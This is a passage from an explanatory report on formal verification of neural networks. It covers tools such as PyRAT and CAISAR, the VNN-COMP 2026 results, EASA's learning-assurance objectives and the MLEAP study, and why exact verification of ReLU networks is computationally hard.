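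This happens if the starting input is (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). With ε = 0.1, x₁ − x₂ is 0.1a − 0.1b, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. The analyser replaces ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with

0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.05 + 0.05c,

where c is the new unknown. The margin becomes 0.35 + 0.15a + 0.05b + 0.05c and lies in [0.1, 0.6]. Intervals would give [0.1, 0.7], and the true range is [0.1, 0.5]. The decision is safe in any case. But suppose a sensitivity criterion required the margin to stay below 0.55. The network meets this criterion, yet the zonotope result is inconclusive.

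One remedy is to split the neuron into two cases. The margin is 2x₁ − 1.7 if x₁ − x₂ is positive, and x₁ + x₂ − 1.7 if it is negative. Neither can exceed 0.5, so two further analyses settle the question.

The other remedy is to split the input. The zonotope limits the margin to 0.43 when x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.0, but to 0.57 when x₁ lies between 1.0 and 1.1, which is still too high. Halving the second range gives limits of 0.48 and 0.54, which completes the proof after four further analyses.

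Tools make such splits only where a result is inconclusive, a strategy called branch and bound. For a ReLU network, neuron splitting turns an incomplete method into a complete verifier, but every undecided neuron can double the number of cases.

PyRAT's developers measured how much computation splitting takes on two standard problems. One consists of 186 properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs. The other consists of 100 local robustness properties of an image classifier with 3,072 inputs and 2.5 million parameters, trained on the CIFAR-100 photograph collection. The developers used both ordinary zonotopes and constrained zonotopes, which add conditions, for example that a ReLU's output is never negative and never below its input.

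| Method | ACAS Xu: proved / refuted / open | Total time | CIFAR-100: proved / refuted / open | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 4 / 13 / 169 | 27 seconds | 0 / 12 / 88 | 100 seconds |
| Constrained zonotopes | 42 / 13 / 131 | 2 minutes | 8 / 12 / 80 | 4 minutes |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting inputs | 138 / 47 / 1 | 49 minutes | 8 / 12 / 80 | 2.3 hours |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting neurons | 83 / 42 / 61 | 3.1 hours | 32 / 12 / 56 | 1.7 hours |

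Splitting the inputs resolved all but one of the ACAS Xu properties. It did not help with the photographs, because narrowing the range of one of the 3,072 inputs hardly changes the result. Splitting neurons did help with the photographs, since one neuron depends on many pixels, but more than half the properties remained unresolved.

PyRAT can also represent a ReLU network exactly and pass the whole problem to a conventional optimisation solver. On a network with 75 hidden neurons, this method proved four properties in 6 seconds, while splitting took about 95 seconds. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have 300 neurons each, the exact method resolved only 36 of the 186 properties in five hours.

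### PyRAT

CEA-List has been developing PyRAT, the Python Reachability Assessment Tool, since 2019. It first looks for a counterexample by trying random inputs and adversarial attacks, then attempts a proof. It reads networks mainly in ONNX, a common exchange format, with more limited support for Keras and PyTorch. It can analyse fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks as well as transformers. PyRAT is closed source, but CEA offers a free academic licence for research and teaching.

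On an ordinary processor, PyRAT also guards against rounding errors by always rounding its bounds outward, so the true value stays within them. It cannot do this on a graphics processor (GPU), which it needs for large networks, so its strongest guarantees are for networks small enough to analyse without one.

One industrial user is the engineering company Technip Energies, which worked with CEA on the 75-neuron network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. Airbus followed the Toulouse team's hybrid design and used PyRAT on versions of ACAS Xu that store their weights as 8-bit integers to suit onboard computers.

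PyRAT has also been used on images of industrial size, in projects including Confiance.ai. Its developers describe classifiers for 224 by 224 pixel images that were about 95 per cent accurate. PyRAT proved local robustness for more than 90 per cent of the test images. This is better evidence of formal proof in industry than Confiance.ai's published accounts of its Renault and Air Liquide cases, which describe tests. But the perturbations were small, and the developers had trained the classifiers specifically to be easier to verify.

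### Results in the international competition

The figures so far come from PyRAT's own developers. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020, provides an independent comparison. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers then scale the points within each benchmark, which is a group of related tasks, so that the best tool scores 100.

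PyRAT came third of 13 tools in a July 2026 verification competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It scored 1,813.6 points in the main track and solved 2,679 of the 3,373 tasks, or 79 per cent. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, scored 2,344.0 points and solved 94 per cent. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University in New York, came second with 2,278.6 points and solved 92 per cent. PyRAT was also third in the smaller extended track.

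This is close to PyRAT's usual position. It came third in 2023, second of eight in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*) and third of seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won all three years. Vibecheck, a new entrant in 2026, finished ahead of PyRAT, which had been in development for seven years. Vibecheck's developers had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

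The table shows how many tasks the three leading tools solved on a selection of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 70 | 123 | 111 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
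| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 119 | 160 | 158 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 110 | 177 | 178 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 15 | 18 | 16 |

Verifying ACAS Xu properties is now routine, though a single property took days in some early experiments. All three tools solved every ACAS Xu task within the time limit of just under two minutes, and PyRAT often needed only about two seconds. PyRAT also solved every task on the aircraft-parts networks, which Collins Aerospace contributed as a realistic industry example.

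The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. PyRAT completed 15 proofs on it, which shows that verification is no longer limited to networks of a few hundred neurons, the scale Reluplex handled in 2017. The perturbations in the VGG-16 benchmark range from a change to one pixel to small changes to every pixel.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. PyRAT solved 19 of 21 tasks on image-generating networks that have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that vary. On the quadrotor network, which has 275 parameters, it solved only 8 of 80. The quadrotor properties cover whole regions of possible flight states, which are much harder to verify than the neighbourhood of one input. To judge whether a proof is feasible, an engineer therefore has to consider the property and the inputs as well as the size of the network.

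PyRAT may have trailed partly because of the choice of tasks. It did much worse than the winner on the quadrotor, transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, all of which the α,β-CROWN team proposed. But Vibecheck matched or came close to α,β-CROWN on most of them, so the tasks do not suit only one tool. PyRAT's institute, CEA-List, also had a member among the organisers, Julien Girard-Satabin.

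PyRAT made no errors in the main track. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, though this count includes missing counterexamples. For certification, a tool that sometimes gives no answer is better than one that is sometimes wrong, because a false proof could put an unsafe network into service. One benchmark tests for false proofs by hiding counterexamples where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. PyRAT solved only 21 of the benchmark's 60 tasks but gave no wrong answers. But its team chose a machine with a GPU for the 2026 competition, so some of the results may lack PyRAT's protection against rounding errors.

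### CAISAR

CAISAR, another CEA-List project, is an open-source platform on which a user writes a property once and has several other tools check it. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) lists nine of these tools, including PyRAT, α,β-CROWN and AIMOS, the testing software that CEA-List used on Renault's welds. CAISAR builds on Why3, a platform for proving properties of ordinary programs. CAISAR accepts neural networks and two older kinds of machine-learning model, support vector machines and gradient-boosted trees. Projects that have used it include Confiance.ai and DeepGreen, a French project on AI for embedded devices.

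CAISAR lets engineers specify properties in their original units, even when the network takes rescaled inputs. For example, one ACAS Xu property concerns an intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away, but the network receives distances rescaled to small numbers. Somebody has to convert the property, and a mistake would make the proof worthless. In CAISAR, the user writes the property in feet and includes the conversion formula. The platform then adds the conversion to the network as extra operations, so that the tools verify both together.

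This convenience slows the tools down. Alberti and colleagues tested the tools on ten ACAS Xu properties, each on one network. PyRAT resolved six in their rescaled form but two in the original units, and ran out of time on the rest. The American tool nnenum resolved all ten in rescaled form and seven in the original units, but crashed on the other three. PyRAT did much better on ACAS Xu in the 2026 competition, which suggests that its version, settings and hardware make a large difference.

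The same experiment showed that a second tool can reveal errors that someone using only one would have no reason to suspect. The Python version of Marabou, an American-Israeli verifier, returned counterexamples to four properties that other tools had proved. Alberti and colleagues traced the problem to an inconsistency between two versions of Marabou and reported it to the developers.

CAISAR can also express properties of more than one network, for example that a compressed network's output never differs from the original's by more than 0.125. An engineer might want to know this before installing the compressed network on a smaller chip. But when Alberti and colleagues tried a property of this type, every tool timed out. The competition's specification language has allowed such properties since 2026, and PyRAT supports much of the new version. PyRAT solved 40 of 50 tasks in an ACAS Xu benchmark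 that exists only in that version.

### decomon and Saimple

Airbus's decomon is an open-source library for networks built with Keras. Its main developer, Mélanie Ducoffe, also led the work on the LARD runway dataset. For each output, decomon calculates two linear formulas in the inputs, one never above the true output and one never below it. The edges of the strip around an undecided ReLU are formulas of this kind. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, starts from the same technique and adds splitting. The formulas alone can leave a result inconclusive, so decomon is most useful as a fast first check or as part of a larger verification process.

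Numalis says its tool Saimple supports convolutional, residual and recurrent networks in the ONNX format. According to Numalis' *Saimple, Static Analyzer for AI Validation*, the tool uses abstract interpretation and "state-of-the-art techniques described in ISO/IEC 24029 standards". Customers can use it as an online service or connect it to their own development software. Numalis names aeronautics and defence as its industrial sectors. It lists its work on MLEAP, a project on EASA's guidance for machine learning, and on AI4DEF, a European defence project.

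Neither decomon nor Saimple took part in VNN-COMP in 2024, 2025 or 2026. Anyone can download decomon and measure its performance, but there appears to be no public benchmark for Saimple. A prospective customer therefore cannot tell from published results how large a network Saimple can handle, how often it is inconclusive or whether it has ever given a wrong answer. PyRAT is also closed source but has competed every year since 2023, so trade secrecy does not fully explain the lack of published results for Saimple.

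## How did European aviation use formal methods in its own rules?

A tool can prove a property of a neural network, but in aviation an authority decides whether the proof counts as evidence. The existing rules gave authorities little basis for this decision, because they assume that an auditor can trace every line of code to a requirement. If a requirement calls for a climb when another aircraft comes too close, the auditor can find the lines of code that implement the climb, and can trace those lines back to the requirement. The auditor can't do this with a single weight in a neural network, because the weight comes from training and affects almost every output.

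*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee that is writing an industry standard on the subject, describes the same gap. In machine learning, the machine develops the low-level design and nobody can trace it directly to what the function is supposed to do, whereas in conventional engineering people design software that others can understand and audit.

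EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, responded with learning assurance. It uses this term for planned activities that give confidence in a machine-learned component, as software assurance does for written code. EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company working on neural networks for aircraft. They published a first report in March 2020 and finished a second project in May 2021. By then, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*, they had investigated every step of what EASA calls the W-shaped process.

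### The W-shaped process and its robustness objectives

EASA's *Concept Paper* describes this process and the objectives a developer should meet. The first version, from December 2021, covered Level 1 systems, which assist a human. Issue 2, from March 2024, added Level 2, in which humans and AI work as a team. The paper is guidance and not yet law.

As in Confiance.ai's method, the W has two halves. The developer verifies the model after training it in the first half, then verifies it again in the second after converting it for the aircraft's hardware. EASA calls the converted version the inference model. Ordinary system engineering and safety assessment continue above both halves.

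Each half requires evidence of robustness. EASA uses "stability" for behaviour on normal inputs and "robustness" for behaviour on adverse ones. Adverse inputs include edge cases, which lie at the limit of one attribute of the domain, and corner cases, which combine several difficult conditions. The table lists the main objectives as described in the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study that three contractors did for EASA.

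| Objective | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| LM-11 | Training on slightly different data produces a model that performs about as well |
| LM-12 | The trained model is stable under small changes to normal inputs |
| LM-13 | The trained model keeps performing in adverse conditions |
| IMP-04 | The trained model's properties survive the conversion to the target hardware |
| IMP-08 | The inference model is robust, including to outliers and unfamiliar inputs |

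LM-11 is unlike anything in the ISO/IEC 24029 series because it concerns the training procedure and not the finished network. The consortium formalised it as follows. Let F be the training procedure and P the performance of a model on a fixed test set T. If two training sets D and D′ share more than N examples, then

|P(F(D), T) − P(F(D′), T)| < ε.

A neural network verifier cannot prove this, because it analyses a single network with fixed weights. The developer has to retrain the model repeatedly on altered data and compare the results.

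### ForMuLA and the life of a bearing

EASA first studied formal methods for learning assurance in detail with Collins Aerospace, an American equipment maker. Their *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) used a network that estimates a bearing's remaining useful life, so that mechanics can replace the bearing before it fails.

The study applied formal methods to the network's stability and robustness. For example, a small measurement error should not change an estimate of 200 hours to 20. Because the output is a number, ISO/IEC would treat a limit on such changes as a sensitivity property.

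Cofer (2023), who presented the work for Collins, compares inputs near the boundary of the operating domain with the abnormal inputs that engineers already use in robustness tests under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard. Certification engineers could therefore see the new objective as an extension of familiar practice. Cofer also says the company's goals included having EASA validate formal methods as a way to meet key certification objectives and "positioning Collins as a tech leader". Collins stood to gain if regulators accepted the technique, as Numalis did at ISO/IEC.

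The main limit was network size, and EASA and Collins concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle networks with many inputs. That limit has since risen considerably for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, as the results on Collins's networks in VNN-COMP 2026 show.

Collins has also used abstract interpretation to bound a network's error across its whole domain, according to a talk published by MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove for each one that the error stays below a threshold at every point. Where a proof succeeds, it replaces a statistical estimate with a guarantee. But the method works only if the network has few inputs, each with known limits, and if the correct output is known throughout each region.

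### MLEAP and the editor of ISO/IEC 24029

The larger study was MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), which ran from May 2022 to May 2024. According to EASA, it had a budget of €1,457,400 from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. The contractors were Airbus Protect, a safety and cybersecurity subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French metrology and testing laboratory; and Numalis.

MLEAP asked how a developer can show that the training data represent the operating domain, that a model will perform as well on new data, and that it is stable and robust. It had three aviation use cases:

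- transcribing radio messages between air traffic controllers and pilots, with a target of at most 10 per cent of words wrong
- finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95 per cent
- ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones.

Arnault Ioualalen, the editor of ISO/IEC 24029, led the Numalis team, according to Numalis' *MLEAP project*, and is an author of the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final report*. The report's executive summary describes Numalis as editor of the ISO/IEC 24029 series.

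The full report cites both Part 1 and Part 2 throughout its chapter on robustness and uses their four robustness properties, six-step workflow and three classes of method. It also matches ISO/IEC's terms with EASA's and finds that they overlap without contradicting each other.

This link is much better documented than any between the French research programmes and the ISO/IEC texts. According to EASA (2024), the first findings from MLEAP went into Issue 2 of the Concept Paper. EASA and the consortium also presented the interim results to the EUROCAE and SAE committee in June 2023. ISO/IEC's vocabulary therefore reached European aviation partly through its editor. The report carries a disclaimer that it expresses the contractors' opinions, not EASA's.

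The consortium also rated ten verification tools, including Numalis's Saimple. Saimple was the only one to receive the top mark for the stability of both trained and inference models, and the only one with any mark for relevance. The consortium considered Saimple and PyRAT the best at handling large networks. It gave α,β-CROWN, the regular winner of VNN-COMP, a lower overall rating than Saimple. The consortium based its ratings on documentation and its "general knowledge" of the tools, and did not run them against each other on the same tasks. The ranking is also weak evidence because Numalis, which sells Saimple, was one of the three contractors.

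### Craters and cosmic rays

One experiment used a small network that decides whether a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale picture from a space lander shows a crater. The researchers used a modified version of ERAN, a tool from ETH Zurich, to try to prove that the network's decision would not change.

They first let every pixel change at once, then modelled two defects that a camera in space might produce. Radiation can leave a bright line across the picture, and reflections in the lens can leave a grey disc with a lighter rim, called a halo.

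| Change to the picture | Share of pictures with a proof |
|---|---|
| Every pixel, by up to 1 brightness level | 86% with zonotopes, 92% with a more precise shape |
| Every pixel, by up to 2 levels | 5% with zonotopes, 12% with the more precise shape |
| Radiation line, intensity up to 15 | 99.8% |
| Radiation line, intensity up to 255 (black to white) | 50.3% |
| Halo, intensity up to 1 | 83.6% |
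| Halo, intensity up to 10 | 33.4% |

Most of the proofs failed for a change of two brightness levels, which is invisible to the eye, because it affected all 1,024 pixels. The radiation line could turn pixels from black to white, but only along a narrow strip, and half the proofs still succeeded. Describing a realistic defect precisely can therefore make a proof both easier and more relevant than allowing for noise in general. The failed proofs are inconclusive and do not show that the network fails on those pictures.

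The crater network also showed why LM-11 matters. The researchers removed more and more of its roughly 1,000 training images and retrained it each time. Accuracy on the remaining training images began at about 97 per cent, then swung by as much as 20 per cent, falling sharply when they had removed about 10 per cent of the images and recovering at 12 per cent. The first images removed mostly showed craters from directly above, and the next mostly showed them at a shallow angle. The network had apparently learned these as two separate kinds of crater, so its accuracy depended on the balance between them, which a proof about the finished network would not have revealed.

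In another test, on heartbeat recordings, Saimple helped find errors in the data. Several recordings whose classification became unstable under small changes turned out to have the wrong label.

### Dents, radio messages and drones

The damage detector was much larger, with more than 21 million parameters. It used YOLOv5, a common design for finding objects in pictures. The original YOLOv5 contains SiLU, a smooth curve that takes a lot of computation to analyse, so the researchers replaced it with LeakyReLU, which consists of two straight segments.

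This saved computing time but changed the network. On a small test set, average precision for dents in ordinary light rose from 52 to 80 per cent, while for dents lit by an LED lamp it fell from 67 to 15 per cent. A proof about the modified network does not necessarily hold for the original, which a developer would probably prefer for pictures taken with the lamp.

Saimple analysed 48 pictures in which the modified detector had marked 105 objects, 61 of them correctly. The perturbation covered only a small area around each object, and each analysis took about 30 minutes. When pixels could change by one level, all the detections stayed stable, including the wrong ones. For larger changes, the calculated ranges were too wide to be useful. These figures partly make up for the lack of VNN-COMP results for Saimple. The tool can process a network of this size, but in this case it could prove stability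 only against tiny local changes.

To study adverse conditions, the researchers tested the original detector on 522 pictures with added blur, noise and brightness. Its performance collapsed at most levels of blur. They did not try to prove anything about these conditions, which a mechanic with a camera is likely to meet.

Speech was harder still because the larger transcription models were too big for the project's graphics processor. The researchers estimated that a single training run on ordinary processors would take 2,000 days, and LM-11 calls for many such runs. An auditor who wanted to repeat them might need access to the developer's computers or equally expensive ones.

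Saimple analysed a few recordings, which the consortium believed nobody had done with formal methods before. It calculated which parts of a recording influenced each word of the transcript. But the hardware could not handle enough noise to find the point at which the words changed, and the researchers did not yet know how to interpret the results. In ordinary tests, one of the models got about nine words in ten wrong on recordings of speakers with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents, even without added noise.

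ACAS Xu again suited formal methods best. The tool nnenum proved seven of ten standard safety properties and found counterexamples to the other three. When it finds a counterexample, however, nnenum does not show which other parts of the region being checked are safe, and an engineer needs to know this to decide where a fallback should take over. The Toulouse team behind the hybrid ACAS Xu design had avoided the problem by checking many small boxes separately.

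Each of the ten properties concerns the networks' advice at one moment, not a sequence of decisions, so the consortium overstates the results when it presents them as proofs of reachability.

Based on this work, the consortium recommended statistical methods for LM-11, formal methods for LM-12, and statistical tests or expert-designed scenarios for LM-13. It found that formal methods can cover a whole domain when there are few inputs. On large networks, they can reveal specific weaknesses if the property is defined precisely and only some of the inputs change at once. The experiments support these recommendations, though for LM-12 on the damage detector, formal methods were applied only to changes of one brightness level.

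### ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard

EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE have been writing a joint standard since 2019 (ED-324 for EUROCAE, ARP6983 for SAE). It is meant to explain in detail how a manufacturer should organise its work, which EASA's objectives do not specify. The committee includes members from industry, authorities and universities.

EUROCAE lists Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales as chairs of its working group, WG-114. Both manufacturers are based in France and helped found Confiance.ai. The document's editor is David Redman of AVSI, an American research cooperative, so the French companies do not control the text.

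The first issue of ED-324 covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. Like the DEEL white paper, it allows only models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The first issue goes no higher than level C, so manufacturers cannot use it for functions that the safety assessment puts at A or B.

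According to the SAE International and EUROCAE presentation, system-level requirements determine the performance, data quality and process that the learned component needs, and the draft sets stricter objectives where a failure would be more serious. The committee treats machine learning safety as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable errors. Its explanation does not mention formal proof or single out robustness. The draft sets objectives but allows different ways to meet them, so a manufacturer could probably still offer a proof as evidence.

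ED-324 is late. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. The committee completed a seventh draft in Brussels, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from anyone who registered, from 1 August to mid-September. EUROCAE first aimed to publish the standard at the end of 2025, then in June 2026. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development that June, and at the end of October 2026 the standard was still a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Guidance on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

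### EASA's rulemaking

EASA has meanwhile started to turn its guidance into rules. It published a proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications, guidance and "acceptable means of compliance", which are methods that EASA agrees in advance to accept. EASA already recognises EUROCAE's standard for conventional software as one such method and could do the same for ED-324.

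The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA wants a framework it can later extend to other areas of aviation. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular fields. EASA intends to amend regulations on air taxis, aircrew, air traffic controllers, drone airspace and aerodromes, among other areas. Its plan for 2024 to 2027 also includes a third issue of the Concept Paper, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

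### What aviation asks for beyond ISO/IEC 24029-2

EASA and ISO/IEC both ask developers to define the operating domain, state the expected behaviour and check the network again on its final hardware. They differ in how much of the system they cover and in the role they give to proof.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | EASA's learning assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training procedure | Not covered | LM-11 |
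| Normal and adverse inputs | "Robustness" covers both | Separate objectives, LM-12 and LM-13 |
| Reasons for the network's output | Relevance, mainly for tasks a human could do | Explainability, for every task |
| The system around the network | An environment model for reachability | Monitoring and fallback as well |
| Formal methods | The subject of the standard | One possible source of evidence |
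| Who accepts the result | The organisation that uses the network | The aviation authority |

The ISO/IEC standards are more precise about the proof, since Part 2 specifies what a stability criterion must contain. EASA's advantage is that someone outside the company examines whether the criterion was worth proving. The maker of a dent detector like MLEAP's could meet Part 2's requirements with a proof that covers one brightness level, and still fail LM-13 because the detector stops working when the camera shakes.

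## Do the standards favour small safety-critical networks, and did the French programmes cause that?

Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 takes several of its main examples from safety-critical uses, but it sets no limit on the size of a network. Small networks are easier to verify for mathematical reasons unrelated to the French programmes. The programmes may have reinforced the interest in safety, but there is little evidence for that. The editor's expertise better explains why formal methods have a separate standard.

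### How strong is the emphasis?

ISO/IEC introduce robustness with two examples in which a mistake can kill someone. The first is a network that processes medical scans. Two scans of the same patient are never identical, because the patient may lie at a slightly different angle, the lighting may change or image processing may add noise. The second is a self-driving vehicle whose cameras and sensors have to cope with changes in weather, pollution and light. Aircraft collision avoidance, where a mistake can also be fatal, comes up twice, once as a case where engineers can define all valid inputs and once to explain reachability.

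The rules on the domain also suit engineering systems best. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, an engineer can write down a minimum and a maximum for each. A chatbot developer can limit the length of a message but can hardly describe everything users will ask. In their 2022 draft, ISO/IEC wrote only that a domain "needs to be" determined by clearly defined attributes to be of practical use. In the published version, they made this a requirement by using "shall".

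Other passages are much broader. ISO/IEC mention language processing, graphs and "Big Code", meaning systems that learn from existing software, and discuss recurrent networks for speech, finance and text. The published version also defines the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and lists an abbreviation for graph neural networks. The draft's lists of terms and abbreviations included neither. ISO/IEC's view that formal methods apply to all types of network also counts against a deliberate preference for small ones.

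The stated purpose is also general. BSI's *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*, a British notice about the European adoption, presents robustness as part of a framework for trustworthy AI systems and does not single out any industry.

The standards emphasise safety in their choice of examples but not in their scope, so a bank could use Part 2 for a network that assesses loans. An emphasis on small networks is harder to find in the text. Engineers are more likely to encounter it when they try to carry out a proof.

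### Why exact proofs become difficult

Once an analyst knows which ReLUs are active and which are inactive, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. Undecided ReLUs add computation, since n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, each of which may need its own check.

An ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that checked a trillion combinations a second would need more than 10⁷⁰ years to check them all.

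A cleverer method might avoid checking them all, but the 2017 paper on Reluplex proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody has found a method that solves every case of any of them quickly.

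The proof relies on a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The question is whether any choice of true and false satisfies every condition. A benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, turns such puzzles into neural networks. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each condition becomes one ReLU. For the condition above, this ReLU could compute

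ReLU(c − a − b).

The result is 1 if c is true while a and b are both false, which is the only way to break the condition. For every other combination of true and false it is 0. The network also has to rule out inputs that are neither true nor false, such as 0.5. Two more ReLUs for each variable x can do this:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these expressions zero. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

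A network needs only 700 ReLUs to encode a puzzle with 100 variables and 500 conditions, so even a small network can be very hard to verify. However, networks trained on ordinary data are usually easier to verify than those built to encode puzzles.

### How verifiers avoid most of the combinations

Verifiers first calculate bounds to find the ReLUs that stay on or off throughout the region under analysis. If this settles 280 of the 300, the remaining 20 allow 1,048,576 combinations, which is still a lot but may be feasible to check.

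Branch and bound then removes combinations in large blocks. If the new bounds prove the property with one undecided ReLU set to off, the verifier can skip 524,288 combinations at once.

*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on neural networks that control other systems, points out that splitting a neuron does not necessarily improve the bounds, because the usual calculation treats each neuron independently and cannot pass on the assumption that one of them is off. β-CROWN, part of the winning competition tool, adds each assumption to the calculation as a constraint. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, it can then bound thousands of branches at once on a GPU.

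A deliberately simple competition entry shows how much splitting matters. SuperSimple, by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, looks for a counterexample and then calculates bounds, but never splits. It proved 54 of the ACAS Xu properties, while the three leading tools each proved 139. Across the main track, it completed 544 proofs and the winner completed 1,982.

Splitting does not fully remove the difficulty. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between scalability and completeness. It reports large speed gains over an older exact method, but its experiments use only the small images of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

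### The largest networks verified by 2026

The table shows which properties the winning tool's results are based on for VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 competition, and for three other kinds of network.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one pixel and the whole image changes slightly | 18 of 18 |
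| Generators of road images, each joined to a network that estimates distance | 500,000 to 68 million | The estimated distance to a vehicle is close to the distance requested | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |

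On the image generators, the winner's 20 solved tasks consist of 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

Proofs about large networks often cover only tiny changes to the input. One benchmark in the competition, MetaRoom, involves robots recognising objects while their cameras move. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a robot's camera would shake if somebody walked past.

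Transformers are difficult to verify at a much smaller scale. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers. To make verification feasible, their developers used fewer layers and attention heads and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. The resulting networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

Developers who want proofs can also have a reason to keep their networks small. Kaulen tried to verify 10,000 properties of each of six image classifiers trained to be robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. About 5 per cent of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time. In one pair of networks, making the layers wider raised accuracy on ordinary images from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent, but the share of images both classified correctly and proved robust fell from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent, and timeouts more than doubled. In the other two pairs,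 the share with a proof changed by less than one percentage point.

Formal methods have also been applied to language, but only to small components. The safeNLP benchmark concerns chatbots that should disclose that they are machines when a user asks. A language model turns the user's sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden units decides whether the user is asking that question. Verifiers check that this small network gives the same answer throughout a region that contains many rephrasings of one sentence. They do not verify the language model, so a new rephrasing could still fall outside the region.

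Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights, which took 27 GB on one GPU or 13.5 GB on each of two. The network had only one hidden layer, and the experiment measured memory use without proving a useful property. On deeper networks, dividing the calculation between GPUs made the bounds much too loose. A method that divides only the storage of the weights left the bounds unchanged and completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network.

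GPT-2, a language model from 2019, already had 1.5 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as VGG-16. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT* by Duong, Le and Nguyen, on a method for verifying large GPT models, but none of the competition's networks was a complete language model.

### Is a standard for so few systems worthwhile?

One objection to Part 2 is that formal proof suits only a small share of the AI systems people use. Chatbots, translation services and most image generators are far too large for it, and often nobody can state mathematically what they should do.

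The usual reply is that proof is meant for components whose failure can kill. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, at Oxford, say that it takes a lot of computation, as does verifying conventional software, so they recommend certification where safety or security is critical. For less critical systems, they suggest methods that need less computation and help developers diagnose problems. Few people would pay for a proof that a word processor never crashes, but proof was worth the effort for Airbus's flight-control software.

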